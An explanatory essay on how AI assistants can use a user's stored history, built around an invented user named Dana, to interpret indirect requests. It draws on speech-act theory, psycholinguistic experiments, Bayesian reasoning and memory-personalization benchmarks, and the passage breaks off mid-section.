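# How AI assistants should use a person's history to understand indirect requests

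## What an indirect request is and what an assistant remembers

An indirect request is a request phrased as something else, such as a question or a remark. "Can you pass the salt?" is phrased as a question about ability, and "It's cold in here" as a report on the temperature, but people use both to get someone else to do something. AI assistants that handle calendars, email and documents constantly receive such requests, and many now keep records of earlier sessions with the same user. Those records can help an assistant work out what a person is asking for, but they can also badly mislead it.

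Take Dana, an invented user whose assistant can read and change her calendar and send email from her account. She has used it for eight months. On a Tuesday afternoon she writes: "Thursday is a bit much." Her Thursday holds six meetings, among them a budget review, a client call and a weekly one-to-one with a colleague named Priya. (Every figure about Dana, here and later, is illustrative.)

Dana may want the assistant to move a meeting or advise her on which one to drop, or she may just be grumbling, in which case a sympathetic reply is enough. Her words fit all three readings, but some misreadings do more harm than others. If the assistant answers a real request with "Sounds like a busy day!", Dana only has to ask again, but if it moves the client call when she was just grumbling, she has to apologize to a confused client.

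### From the literal meaning to the request

*Indirect Speech Acts* (1979, first published in 1975), by the philosopher John Searle, describes cases in which a speaker "means what he says, but also means something more." His example is "I want you to do it." The speaker states a wish and, by stating it, makes a request, which is the main purpose of speaking. So if Dana is asking for a move, she also means that Thursday is too full, and a good reply may need to address both. Some philosophers object that a question like the one about the salt is still only a question, which happens to work as a request. That dispute matters little here, because an assistant has to decide what to do either way.

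In Searle's account, a request requires that the hearer can do the act, that the speaker wants it done, that it is a future act of the hearer's, and that the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. A speaker can make a request indirectly by asking about or stating one of these conditions, such as the hearer's ability ("Can you...?") or the speaker's wish ("I want you to..."). A speaker can also give a reason for doing the act and let the hearer infer the request. If Dana's remark is a request, it gives a reason in this way.

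To infer the request from the condition, the hearer needs some assumption about why people speak. Grice (1975) supplied one in *Logic and Conversation* with his cooperative principle, which is roughly that people in a conversation contribute what its shared purpose calls for at that point. He added more specific maxims: speakers should give enough information but not too much, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative.

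Searle laid out the reasoning for the salt in ten steps. Slightly compressed, they run:

1. The speaker has asked whether the hearer is able to pass the salt.
2. The speaker is cooperating, so the question has some point.
3. Nothing about a dinner table suggests a theoretical interest in the hearer's abilities, and the speaker almost certainly knows that the answer is yes.
4. The question therefore probably has a point beyond the literal one.
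5. Ability to do something is a condition of any request to do it, and the speaker has just raised that condition for passing the salt.
6. People at dinner use salt and hand it round, so the speaker quite likely wants it.
7. With no other plausible point in sight, the speaker is probably requesting the salt.

Nobody consciously goes through these steps at dinner. They are a reconstruction of what the hearer must in some way know, and they show why Dana's remark is hard to interpret. Step 3 fails because complaining about a full day is reason enough to speak, so the assistant has no cause to look for another meaning. Step 7 fails because Dana could still be looking for advice or sympathy. Even if the assistant decides that the remark is a request, a crowded Thursday could be a reason to move the budget review, cancel the meeting with Priya, shorten everything by ten minutes or decline new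 invitations.

The inference therefore depends mostly on step 6, the background knowledge. Anyone who has eaten at a table has the knowledge needed to understand the request for salt. Understanding Dana requires knowing what she tends to want when she says this sort of thing, and only someone who has dealt with her before knows that.

Such facts fit Grice's account of how a hearer works out an implied meaning. The hearer draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know or assume that they both do. Eight months of records about Dana are unusually detailed background knowledge. The last condition is harder to meet, because Dana may not know what her assistant has kept. (Common ground, which is what two parties both know and both know that they share, is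 discussed with the learning of habitual wording.)

In Grice's account, a speaker can also cancel an implied meaning, as Dana would by adding "but leave it as it is." The implied meaning may be indeterminate when several explanations would each make the remark cooperative. Dana may not have decided whether she wants a meeting moved, in which case even a more capable assistant would have no decision to infer.

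### Conventional forms and hints

Indirect requests differ in how much the hearer must know to understand them. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Herbert Clark (1979) distinguished two kinds of convention that make some of them easy. Conventions of means are accepted ways of making a request, such as asking in English whether the hearer is able to do something. Conventions of form concern the wording, which is why "Can you pass the salt?" is idiomatic and "Is it possible for you to pass the salt?" is less so, although both ask about the same ability. "This soup needs salt" is a hint that uses neither kind of convention. To take it as a request, the hearer has to know things about the situation, for instance that the speaker has just tasted the soup and that the salt is within the hearer's reach.

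Clark tested the difference on people who knew nothing about the speaker. A caller telephoned 150 shops around San Francisco to ask when they closed, using one of five wordings with 30 shops each. When asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", 97% of merchants simply gave the time, and none answered only "yes." When asked "Do you close before seven tonight?", 13% answered only the literal question. Merchants also interrupted to have the less conventional wordings repeated or clarified, 14% of the time for "Do you close...?" and 17% for "I was wondering whether you close...", but never for the other three. Clark points out that the conventional wordings also said more explicitly what the caller wanted, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of convention from that of explicitness. In requests to an assistant, the two usually occur together.

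A conventional request can also be a real question. Clark's example is "Can you tell me the square root of ten?", asked of someone holding a table of square roots or someone reading the newspaper. Both hear a request, but the newspaper reader also hears a real question about ability, and for that person the request holds only if the answer is yes. "Can you move the budget review?" may work the same way if Dana is unsure whether her assistant is allowed to change a meeting someone else set up. The assistant can understand all this without knowing Dana, but her habits become useful with the hint. There, according to Clark, the hearer must select the most likely indirect meaning from many possible ones and then, as a separate problem, judge how likely it is that the speaker meant it.

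### How well models understand a stranger

Recent models handle conventional forms almost without error but do noticeably worse on hints. The best evidence comes from *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which introduces READI, a test of 102 items, 57 in Korean and 45 in English. Each item pairs an indirect request with a picture of the scene, and the model picks one of four possible intentions. Kim and colleagues graded the requests by how far the wording is from what the speaker wants. A strong hint contains something related to the request and takes one step of inference, while a mild hint contains nothing related to it and takes two or more. For the two general-purpose commercial models among the eight they tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, average accuracy was as follows:

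| Kind of request | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional form | "Can you open the window?" | 93% | 100% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 100% | 86% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 70% | 75% |

"Thursday is a bit much" mentions neither a meeting nor a change, so it is a mild hint. In most of the errors that Kim and colleagues examined, the model took the utterance as a plain statement and chose an option that merely described the situation.

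The 45 English items are split over three grades, so each grade has about fifteen and one item shifts a model's score for that grade by about seven points. Newer versions of both models have since come out. The multiple-choice format also helps the models a great deal, and Dana's assistant gets no list of options. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the pictures, so that each utterance came with an unrelated scene, Gemini 3 fell from 93% to 80% in English and GPT-5.2 from 82% to 73%. The drop shows, as they say, that the pictures matter. But a model that picks the right one of four options 80% of the time with the wrong picture is getting most of its answers from the words and the options.

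An older study is better designed to test for the opposite mistake, hearing a request where there is none. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 240 items in pairs, each pair placing the same Korean sentence in two short scenes. "It's nice outside" is information when a wife getting ready to go out has asked about the weather. It is a suggestion when a wife says it to a husband who has spent the weekend on the sofa. Twelve models from 2023 and 2024, along with 52 people, chose among four descriptions of what the speaker was doing. People scored 78% overall, and the best models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, scored 72% and 71%.

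The two models' totals were nearly equal, but they made different kinds of errors, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. GPT-4 was right on 85% of the plain statements and 58% of the indirect acts, so it leaned towards the literal reading, as most of the models did. Claude 3 Opus leaned the other way, with 75% of the indirect acts right but only 69% of the plain statements. An assistant that leaned towards the literal reading would miss many of Dana's requests. One that leaned the other way would catch more of them, but would presumably also act on some complaints that weren't requests.

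The hardest items for everyone were statements meant to get the hearer to do something, which is the form of Dana's remark. People got 72% of these right, Claude 3 Opus 63% and GPT-4 38%. Statements of opinion were easier than statements of fact. When a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold," 51 of the 52 people recognized a request. When restaurant staff told a waiting queue "It's sold out," all 52 people and all twelve models took it as information, although the answer key listed it as a suggestion to go elsewhere. The key may well be wrong. The result also suggests a limit to what anyone can infer from the words and the scene alone, since the people in this study knew no more about the speakers than the models did.

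Neither study included information about the speaker's history, and each item has one right answer regardless of who is speaking. The scores are therefore a baseline for an assistant on its first day with Dana. They don't measure how much eight months of working with Dana would help.

### How an assistant keeps a history

A language model does not by itself retain anything between sessions. Other software, called the memory system, places text about Dana's past in the model's input alongside her new message. The memory system selects what to store from past sessions and what to show the model later. A user's personal history is the material this system keeps about them, including their wording, choices, reactions and stated preferences. Three memory system designs are common, and products often combine them.

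The simplest form of memory is a summary file, perhaps a page long, which the model reads at the start of every session. Its main advantage is that the model doesn't have to search for it. But condensing eight months into a page tends to remove exact wording, dates and exceptions. Ten different remarks about busy days may be reduced to "Dana dislikes crowded days."

Another design extracts short facts from each conversation, such as "Dana moved her one-to-one with Priya from Thursday to Friday," and stores them as separate entries. When a new message arrives, the system searches the store and passes the closest matches to the model. The search usually compares meanings. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The store can grow very large without filling the model's input, but the model can't use any entry that the search fails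 to return.

The remaining design keeps the raw messages and searches those. It preserves Dana's exact words, so a search on "Thursday is a bit much" may well find "Tuesday is a bit much" from March. But the old message is of little use unless the assistant also finds out what happened next, which may be four messages later or only in the calendar's change log.

The choice of design affects which parts of the past can help. Suppose Dana once wrote, "Never move a client meeting without asking me first." That sentence has little in common with "Thursday is a bit much," so a search based on the new message could easily miss it when it matters. If it were in a summary file, the model would see it every time. Search works better for finding her turns of phrase, since a summary is likely to have paraphrased them.

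### Four kinds of history

Whatever the storage, a personal history mixes materials that do different work. The table gives one illustrative entry of each kind for Dana.

| Kind | What the records contain | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual wording | Dana has written "a bit much" ten times. Eight were about a full day: after six she had a meeting moved, after one she asked for advice, after one she let it drop. Two were about the tone of a draft email. | What she is asking for |
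| Past choices | Of twelve meetings she has moved, nine were internal one-to-ones and none was with a client. | Which meeting she would move |
| Stated preferences | "I like to keep my mornings free for writing." | Which new time she would like better |
| Standing instructions | "Never move a client meeting without asking me first." | What the assistant may do |

Habitual wording shows what this person has meant by a phrase before. It is the only kind of evidence in the table that bears directly on whether Dana's remark is a request at all. Past choices show what Dana has done, including how she reacted to the assistant's actions, such as by undoing a change, but not why. She may have moved nine one-to-ones because she thinks them unimportant, or because Priya is always willing to reschedule. A stated preference is in Dana's own words, but it describes what she likes in general, so she may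 accept a morning meeting the same afternoon she states it without contradicting herself.

A standing instruction is an explicit rule that holds until the user withdraws it. Unlike the rest, it doesn't require the assistant to infer what Dana probably wants. It limits what the assistant may do even when strong evidence suggests Dana wants something else. Dana creates one by stating it, even in a single sentence, and no number of past moves can substitute for that statement.

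A memory system that condenses conversations into short entries can easily turn a record of a habit into an order. For example, it might rewrite "Dana moves one-to-ones when a day is full" as "When a day is full, move Dana's one-to-ones." A model that reads the second version in a later session cannot tell that Dana never gave that order, unless the entry also keeps her original words and the date she wrote them.

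## Learning what a person's habitual wording means

Dana has called a full day "a bit much" eight times before, and after six of those remarks a meeting was moved. If the assistant concludes that she uses the phrase to ask for free time, it has learned something about her idiolect, which is one person's way of using words, including what their set phrases usually mean. Philosophers often use the term more strictly than an assistant needs to. *Idiolects* (Barber and Garcia Ramirez, 2025) defines it as a language that can be specified by facts about a single individual, without mentioning their community.

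A dialect, by contrast, belongs to a group. "Let's table the budget review" usually proposes discussing it now if the speaker is British and postponing it if the speaker is American. An assistant can get that right by knowing where Dana learned her English, without any record of what she has said. Nearly all English speakers share other conventions, such as "a bit much" meaning excessive and "Can you...?" often opening a request. The step from "this day is excessive" to "take something off it" is peculiar to Dana. A stranger has to interpret her phrase as a hint, but someone who knows her can treat it almost like "Can you...?", as a conventional form that only one person uses.

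What Dana means by "a bit much" is a different fact from "Dana dislikes full days," though a memory system could easily record it that way. Either fact could change without the other. Dana might come to enjoy most busy days and still say "a bit much" when she wants relief from one. Or she might go on disliking them but start writing "Thursday is grim" instead, and then the entry about "a bit much" would no longer help. A preference is evidence of what would please her even when she has said nothing, while knowledge of her wording only helps an assistant interpret those words when she uses them.

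### Davidson's prior and passing theories

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Donald Davidson asked how listeners understand people who use words in ways no dictionary records. The title is a line from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets." Listeners have little trouble understanding her because the standard meaning is absurd in context and the similar sound leads them to the words she wanted.

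Davidson explained this by distinguishing two "theories," a term he used loosely, since a listener need not be able to state either. The listener's prior theory is how they are prepared in advance to interpret a particular speaker, and their passing theory is how they do interpret the utterance. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the listener's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends the listener to use. Communication succeeds when the two passing theories agree, even if the prior theories differ, as they do when someone meets Mrs Malaprop for the first time and still understands her.

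On its first day with Dana, the assistant's prior theory is the one it would use for any English speaker. After eight months the theory includes her use of "a bit much." If she then writes "Thursday is a bit much, but I'm looking forward to it," the assistant should settle on a passing theory in which the phrase asks for nothing. Davidson held that a prior theory includes every feature of the speaker's idiolect that the listener can take into account before the utterance begins, so listeners have different prior theories for different speakers. A personal history supplies material for a prior theory. It can't settle the reading by itself, because the speaker may provide new clues in the very act of speaking. (How much weight each side should get is a matter of probability, which the next section works through.)

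A memory system can also go wrong by storing a one-time interpretation as a habit. A passing theory fits one occasion, and Davidson points out that realizing afterwards how to interpret an utterance better does not necessarily give the listener a better theory for the next one. If Dana once types "Thursday is a bit mulch" and the assistant understands her, it has no reason to store "mulch" as her word for "much."

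Strictly, Davidson's theories cover only what he calls first meaning, roughly the literal meaning of a speaker's words on a given occasion. A request can go beyond first meaning. In his example, Diogenes tells Alexander, "I would have you stand from between me and the sun." Diogenes intends Alexander to understand the sentence and move as a result, and he intends the exchange to leave posterity a good anecdote. Similarly, Dana's first meaning is that Thursday is too full, and the request is a further purpose. Saying that "a bit much" means "free up time" therefore stretches Davidson's terms, but the difference between being ready to hear a request and actually hearing one still holds.

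Davidson concluded from this that no set of rules learned beforehand could explain communication, because people need not share the rules they bring to a conversation, and they work out the interpretation they do share only as they talk. Overhearing is a good objection. Suppose Priya hears Dana tell someone on the phone that Thursday is a bit much. Dana isn't choosing her words for Priya, and Priya can't look puzzled or ask what she means. If Priya understands anyway, she probably already had an interpretation that fitted, which suggests that shared conventions explain more of communication than Davidson allowed. He could reply that Priya still forms a passing theory from the tone and the situation. She does, but she has far fewer ways to correct it. An assistant that studies Dana's old emails to other people is in Priya's position, so it should rely more on the ordinary meanings of her words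 when interpreting those emails than when interpreting a message Dana wrote to it.

### Common ground and conceptual pacts

Dana's messages to the assistant differ from her old emails because she and the assistant both saw what followed. Each knows the other saw it, so it becomes part of their common ground. Herbert Clark, who ran the telephone experiment with the shops, later divided common ground into two kinds in *Using Language* (1996). Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, and personal common ground comes from shared experiences. Pollmann and Krahmer (2017) give an example of the personal kind. In a word game, a wife described "mini-skirt" as the thing she was not allowed to wear to Supercross, and her husband got it immediately, though the clue would have been useless to another player with equally good English.

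Saying something to someone does not by itself put it in common ground. According to *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a speaker can't know that she has succeeded until the hearer gives evidence of understanding. Dana gets such evidence when the assistant replies, "Thursday does look full, so I've moved your one-to-one with Priya to Friday." If she answers "perfect," the assistant gets some evidence too. If it moves the meeting without telling her, she may not find out until Thursday, and she may never connect the move with her remark.

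Through exchanges like this, people also come to agree on names for things. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark had pairs of people match picture cards, with one person describing the cards for the other to find. When a set contained both a sports car and a station wagon, "the car" was ambiguous, so speakers used a more specific name such as "the sportscar." When the sports car was later the only car in the set, "the car" would have been enough, but speakers tended to keep the longer name. Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of an object in a certain way. Pacts varied greatly between pairs. In one of their studies, people in different conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object.

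Speakers seem to remember which partner they agreed on a name with. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) discusses a study in which speakers described abstract shapes to one partner for four rounds, to a new partner for four more, and then to the original partner again. Speakers hedged at first with the new partner and could end up using a different name, such as "the anchor." When the original partner returned, they went back to the original name with little or no disruption, although they had used the other one more recently.

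Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested what happens when a partner drops an agreed term. Each of 24 participants worked with a speaker, actually a member of the research team, until both regularly used the same name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder." Then either that speaker or a newcomer who had been out of the room asked for the object, using the old name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe." Participants responded to the old name equally quickly with either speaker, but they were about 286 milliseconds slower to find the object when the original speaker used the new name than when the newcomer did. A newcomer has no reason to know the old name, but a partner who stops using it may be talking about something else. Children between three and five react similarly, and in a later study some protested aloud at the new term.

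The same reasoning applies to Dana. If she has always used "a bit much" to ask for relief and today writes "Thursday's going to be quite a day," the change of wording is some evidence that she isn't asking for it. The evidence is weak because people don't usually keep to one phrase as strictly as speakers in a laboratory do.

Such effects depend only partly on who is speaking. *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015) combined eye-tracking data from ten experiments. Hearing an established name from the person who established it helped listeners slightly, but the advantage faded by about 700 milliseconds after the name began. Listeners also made allowance for a newcomer's new name, but only from around that point, and this effect lasted. The largest and most consistent effect came from whether the name was the established one. Kronmüller and Barr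 estimate that between a third and just over half of that effect had nothing to do with the speaker's identity. In one of the ten experiments, an established name saved listeners about 1,500 milliseconds, and it made no reliable difference whether the current speaker had been party to it.

So people carry one person's wording over to another person, and correct for it late, if at all. In one experiment, listeners who also had to remember a string of digits made the correction much later, which suggests correcting takes effort. An assistant could do better if its memory system recorded who wrote each phrase. All these experiments dealt with names for objects, mostly odd shapes without an ordinary name, and with agreements made in a single session. They support the idea that people form private conventions and expect partners to keep to them. None required a listener to decide whether a remark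 was a request, and none covered a period close to eight months.

### Does closeness help?

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) found in *The closeness-communication bias* that being close to a listener raised people's confidence in being understood much more clearly than it raised actual understanding.

The first study tested listeners. A director, who was either a friend or a stranger, told the participant which objects to move in a grid of sixteen slots, five of which only the participant could see into. The director might say "the mouse," meaning a computer mouse, while one of those five slots held a toy mouse. The participant should have ignored the toy, since the director couldn't know about it. Participants looked at the hidden object about equally often with a friend (63%) and a stranger (65%), but they were slower to correct themselves with a friend. They reached for and moved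 the wrong object on 24% of trials with a friend, compared with 15% with a stranger.

The other two studies tested speakers, one with 60 students in well-acquainted pairs and the other with 24 couples who had been married for 14 years on average. Each speaker read out ten ambiguous phrases, trying to convey one of four listed meanings for each. "What have you been up to?" could express irritation at someone's lateness, interest in how they were, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. Speakers expected their friend or spouse to do much better than the strangers at identifying the intended meaning. Friends did only marginally better, and spouses had no statistically detectable advantage. Husbands and wives were also more confident when listening to each other, but nobody's confidence tracked their accuracy.

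Fourteen years of shared history may still be useful despite this result. The experimenters assigned the meanings, so a husband who knew what his wife usually meant by "What have you been up to?" couldn't use that knowledge and had to rely mainly on her tone of voice. The study also had only twelve sessions of couples, so it could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. Savitsky and colleagues suggest that partners who work together in a narrow domain, such as a chef and a sous-chef, may understand each other unusually well within it. An assistant that mostly rearranges Dana's calendar also works in a narrow domain, which makes it more like the sous-chef than the spouse.

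The findings are even weaker evidence about a machine listener. The proposed explanation is that people assume their friends see things as they do, and so make less effort to consider the friend's view. *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021), a follow-up on the causes of the bias, treats as a presumption the similar idea that people start from their own view and adjust too little. There is no reason to suppose that a language model becomes less likely to consider Dana's view after eight months with her. But it could make the same kind of mistake as the participants with the toy mouse. For example, Dana might write "move the review," meaning the budget review, and the assistant might pick a contract review from an invitation that she hasn't opened. The grid experiment would be a good model for testing this, with short and long histories in place of strangers and friends.

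The bias is more relevant to Dana, who is human. After months of good guesses, she may expect the assistant to understand more than it does, and her hints may get shorter. That is also an extrapolation, since the speakers in the study were addressing people, not software. But it would be a mistake to treat her impression that the assistant "just gets her" as a measure of its accuracy.

### When the words are not quite Dana's

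An idiolect is one person's habitual wording, but memory systems usually store messages by account and tend to treat every message as a sincere sample of how the account's owner talks. Someone else may have written a message, or the owner may not have written it sincerely.

Suppose Dana has only one half-hour meeting on Friday and jokes, "Friday is a bit much." The joke works only because the phrase still has its usual meaning. Davidson argues that irony in general relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. The assistant should therefore not change its entry for "a bit much." If it counted the joke as a ninth remark about a full day, the phrase would look like a less reliable sign of a request than it is. Irony becomes part of someone's idiolect only when it is regular enough for a listener to expect it, as with a person who says "marvellous" only about disasters.

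A shared account does more damage. Suppose Dana's deputy, Tom, sometimes types from her account, and five of the six remarks that led to a moved meeting were his. Dana herself then made three remarks, of which one led to a move, one to advice and one to nothing. Pooling the two records would make the assistant confident in a pattern that fits neither person. The participants in the pact experiments knew who was talking, but the assistant may have only indirect signs, such as a message that refers to Dana in the third person. If it can't tell who wrote the old messages, it should give them less weight, even if it is certain that Dana wrote the new one.

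When a user types words that someone else dictated, the user's own habits are poor evidence of what those words mean. Suppose Dana's manager, Luis, tells her over the phone to "put down that Thursday is a bit much," and she types "Luis says Thursday is a bit much." The assistant should interpret Luis's words as it would a stranger's, and the memory system shouldn't record them as examples of Dana's wording. What Dana wants done with the message is a separate question, since she might be asking for a change or just reporting his mood. If she leaves out "Luis says," the assistant may have no way to know that the words aren't hers.

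Phrases that a person picks up from the assistant are the trickiest to interpret. In *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, Stoyanchev and Stent (2009) found that users of a telephone bus-information system adopted the system's way of expressing times. Suppose the assistant has often offered to "rebalance" a full day, and Dana now writes "rebalance Thursday." In one respect her wording is excellent evidence of what she means, since both of them have seen what the assistant does when it "rebalances" a day. But it is poor evidence of how Dana talks to anyone else, and she may not have adopted the whole meaning. If the assistant has always used "rebalance" for moving internal meetings, she may think it covers client calls too. Her reactions to what the assistant did after she used the word are better evidence of her meaning than the number of times she has used it.

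### Records that only one side knows about

Dana knows that her assistant remembers some things, but she may never have seen the list. A record she doesn't know about is private knowledge about her and, by definition, not common ground, even if it is accurate. The assistant can make its understanding of a phrase common ground by showing it to her and letting her confirm or correct it, which is the kind of evidence that Clark and Brennan describe.

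A private record can still be good evidence of what she means. In a 2007 study by Shintel and Keysar, which Kronmüller and Barr review, listeners learned a speaker's names for objects by watching a video, either alone or with the speaker. Only those who watched with the speaker could assume the speaker knew they had learned the names. When the speaker later changed a name, both groups were delayed by about the same amount. People evidently use what they know of a speaker's habits even when the speaker may be unaware that they know it. Barr et al. (2025) acknowledge in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* that researchers still dispute how early and how strongly common ground affects comprehension.

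What Dana believes about the assistant's memory also limits what she can intend. Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument," but Davidson argues that he can't mean that, because he knows Alice has no way of understanding him so. Similarly, if Dana thinks every session starts from nothing, she can't be using "a bit much" as a private shorthand with the assistant. She might still be hinting, as she would to any competent stranger, but someone who wanted a meeting moved would probably spell it out. If she has watched the phrase work six times, she can use it as shorthand, and a request is more likely. An assistant that ignores what she believes will treat the same eight records as equally strong evidence in both situations.

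The assistant can also lose a shared meaning that the user remembers. Dana may remember a phrase that she and the assistant settled on in April, while the memory system has condensed that month's conversations into two lines that omit it. She then relies on an understanding the assistant no longer has, and the misunderstanding will look to her like carelessness.

The assistant should therefore use its private records to estimate what Dana means, but it shouldn't present them as something the two of them have agreed on. Suppose Dana says "Thursday is a bit much" and the assistant replies "The usual?" If she has never noticed that she has a usual, she can't tell what she would be saying yes to. The section on presumption covers whether acting on these records can wrong her by treating her as predictable.

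## Weighing past behavior against the words of the present request

Dana's past bears on "Thursday is a bit much" in two ways. It shows how often she wants a meeting moved on a full day, whatever she writes, and it shows which words she tends to use when she does want that. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

P(intention | words, history) ∝ P(words | intention, history) × P(intention | history)

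The bar means "given," and ∝ means "is proportional to." The left side is the posterior, the probability that Dana has a certain intention once the assistant has read her message. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that she would use these words if she had that intention. The last term is the prior, the probability that she had that intention before she wrote anything today. To get probabilities, the assistant calculates the product for each possible intention and divides it by the sum of all the products.

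Past choices bear mainly on the prior, and Dana's idiolect bears on the likelihood. (Davidson's "prior theory" is something else despite the name. Much of what it contains, such as her use of "a bit much," belongs in the likelihood.)

### A worked example

Dana's record of eight remarks about full days isn't enough for this calculation, because it leaves out the days when she didn't write "a bit much." A larger record, also illustrative, includes those days. In eight months she has had 120 crowded days. She wanted a meeting moved on 40 of them and not on the other 80. She wrote "a bit much" on 16 of the 40 and on 4 of the 80.

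The prior probability that she wants a meeting moved is 40/120, or one third. The likelihood of the phrase is 16/40 = 0.4 if she wants a meeting moved and 4/80 = 0.05 if she doesn't. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133 and 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.033. The first is four times the second, so the posterior probability that she wants a meeting moved is 0.8.

Odds give the same answer faster. Before she writes, the odds that she wants a move are 1 to 2. She is eight times as likely to use the phrase if she wants a move as if she doesn't, so reading it multiplies the odds by eight, to 4 to 1. A listener for whom the phrase is uninformative multiplies by one and stays at one third. That listener may know Dana's calendar habits perfectly well, and lacks only her idiolect. (Whether 0.8 is enough to act on depends on the cost of a mistake, which a later section takes up.)

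Keeping the two factors separate lets the assistant adjust its estimate when the day is different. Suppose Friday has only three meetings, and Dana has wanted a meeting moved on one in ten such days. If she is still eight times as likely to say "a bit much" when she wants a move as when she doesn't, the odds that she wants one go from 1 to 9 up to 8 to 9, a probability of just under half. An assistant that had stored only "'a bit much' means move something, 80% of the time" would still estimate 80%.

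The words of the present request enter through the likelihood, so clear enough words can outweigh even a strong habit. Say Dana writes, "Thursday is a bit much, but leave it as it is." People who want a meeting moved hardly ever write that. If someone who wants no change is 100 times more likely to write it, the odds that Dana wants a move fall from 1:2 to 1:200. Even if she had wanted a move on 90% of crowded days, the posterior probability that she wants one now would be only about 8%. With a vague hint, the prior would matter much more. The assistant therefore doesn't need a separate rule that present words beat past behavior.

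Her words fit all six meetings about equally well, so the assistant can only judge which one to move from her past choices. If three quarters of the meetings she moves are internal one-to-ones, as in her earlier record, the probability that she wants an internal one-to-one moved is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6.

The 4 in 80 is the least reliable figure in the example. If the true count were 8, the posterior would drop to two thirds. A memory system is also most likely to lose those 4 remarks, because nothing happened after them. A system that stores only the remarks that led to a change keeps the 16, drops the 4 and makes the phrase look like a certain sign that Dana wants a meeting moved. The 80 days are uncertain too, because the assistant sees what Dana did and not what she wanted. On some of those days she may have wanted a meeting moved but put up with the original time.

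### Counting the same evidence twice

Dana wrote "a bit much" on 20 days and wanted a meeting moved on 16 of them. This gives 0.8 again, because counting only the days with the phrase is another way to get the posterior. An assistant that treats this 0.8 as the prior and then applies the likelihood ratio uses the phrase twice, once to pick out the 20 days and again to update on them. It multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by eight, gets 32 to 1, and ends up 97% sure instead of 80%.

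This mistake is easy to avoid when the calculation is written out, but easy to make with a memory system. An entry such as "When Dana calls a day a bit much, she usually wants a meeting moved" is already a posterior. The model reads it alongside a new message containing the phrase, and perhaps several of the old messages the entry was based on. These look like separate evidence even though they all come from the same 20 days. A language model doesn't normally multiply odds, so experiments are needed to find out how much it overcounts in practice. An entry that kept all four counts would at least make the correct calculation possible.

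### Reasoning about the speaker's choice of words

An assistant often has no counts from which to estimate a likelihood. Rational Speech Act theory, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), offers another way to get one. The listener assumes that the speaker chooses words to be informative, then infers from those words what the speaker probably meant.

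Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use only one word. She says "blue." Literally, the word fits both the blue square and the blue circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle," which fits nothing else. In a simple version of the theory, speakers choose among the words that fit the object they mean, and they choose a word twice as often if it fits half as many objects. A speaker who means the blue square then says "blue" half the time, since "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" only a third of the time. If the two objects were equally likely before she spoke, the listener should conclude there is a 60% chance that she means the blue square.

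This simple version would mislead an assistant about Dana. It would count her vague sentence as evidence against a request because she could have written "Can you move something on Thursday?" But she hinted with this phrase on 16 of the 40 days when she wanted something moved, so she doesn't choose words that way. Her history is useful here because it lets the assistant consider how she actually makes requests instead of how an idealized speaker would.

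Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) drew on the theory in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* to describe three levels of memory use. At the lowest level, an assistant ignores what it has stored and matches the request to a likely intention. At the next, which they call literal, it also lets stored preferences that resemble the request shape the answer. At the highest level, called pragmatic, it applies Bayes' rule as above and considers how a user with these preferences would have phrased each possible intention.

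In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help with sleep. A search for similar memories returns the music preference because both it and the request are about listening, so a literal assistant recommends fast tracks. A pragmatic assistant would consider that someone who wanted a strong beat would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping.

Similarity to the request is a poor guide to whether a memory matters. When Feng and colleagues used a standard similarity measure to sort preferences into three categories of relevance, it was right 36% of the time, about the same as guessing. A stricter cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases another. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the model only the memories that closely resembled the request. Memories from one part of a user's life were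 then wrongly used in answers about another in 24.4% of cases, down from 56.2%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

### RPEval and the difficulty of ignoring a preference

Over-personalization is letting personal history shape a response when it should have no influence, and under-personalization is ignoring history that the assistant needed to understand the request. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, RPEval, that tests for both. Each basic case pairs a short everyday request with one stored preference and a label for the role the preference should play. "Ignore" means the preference should play no role, as when someone who likes blue asks for a reading list. "Support" means it can improve the answer but a general answer would also do, as when someone who likes spicy food asks about restaurants. "Dominate" means the answer must respect it, as when a vegetarian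 asks what to eat.

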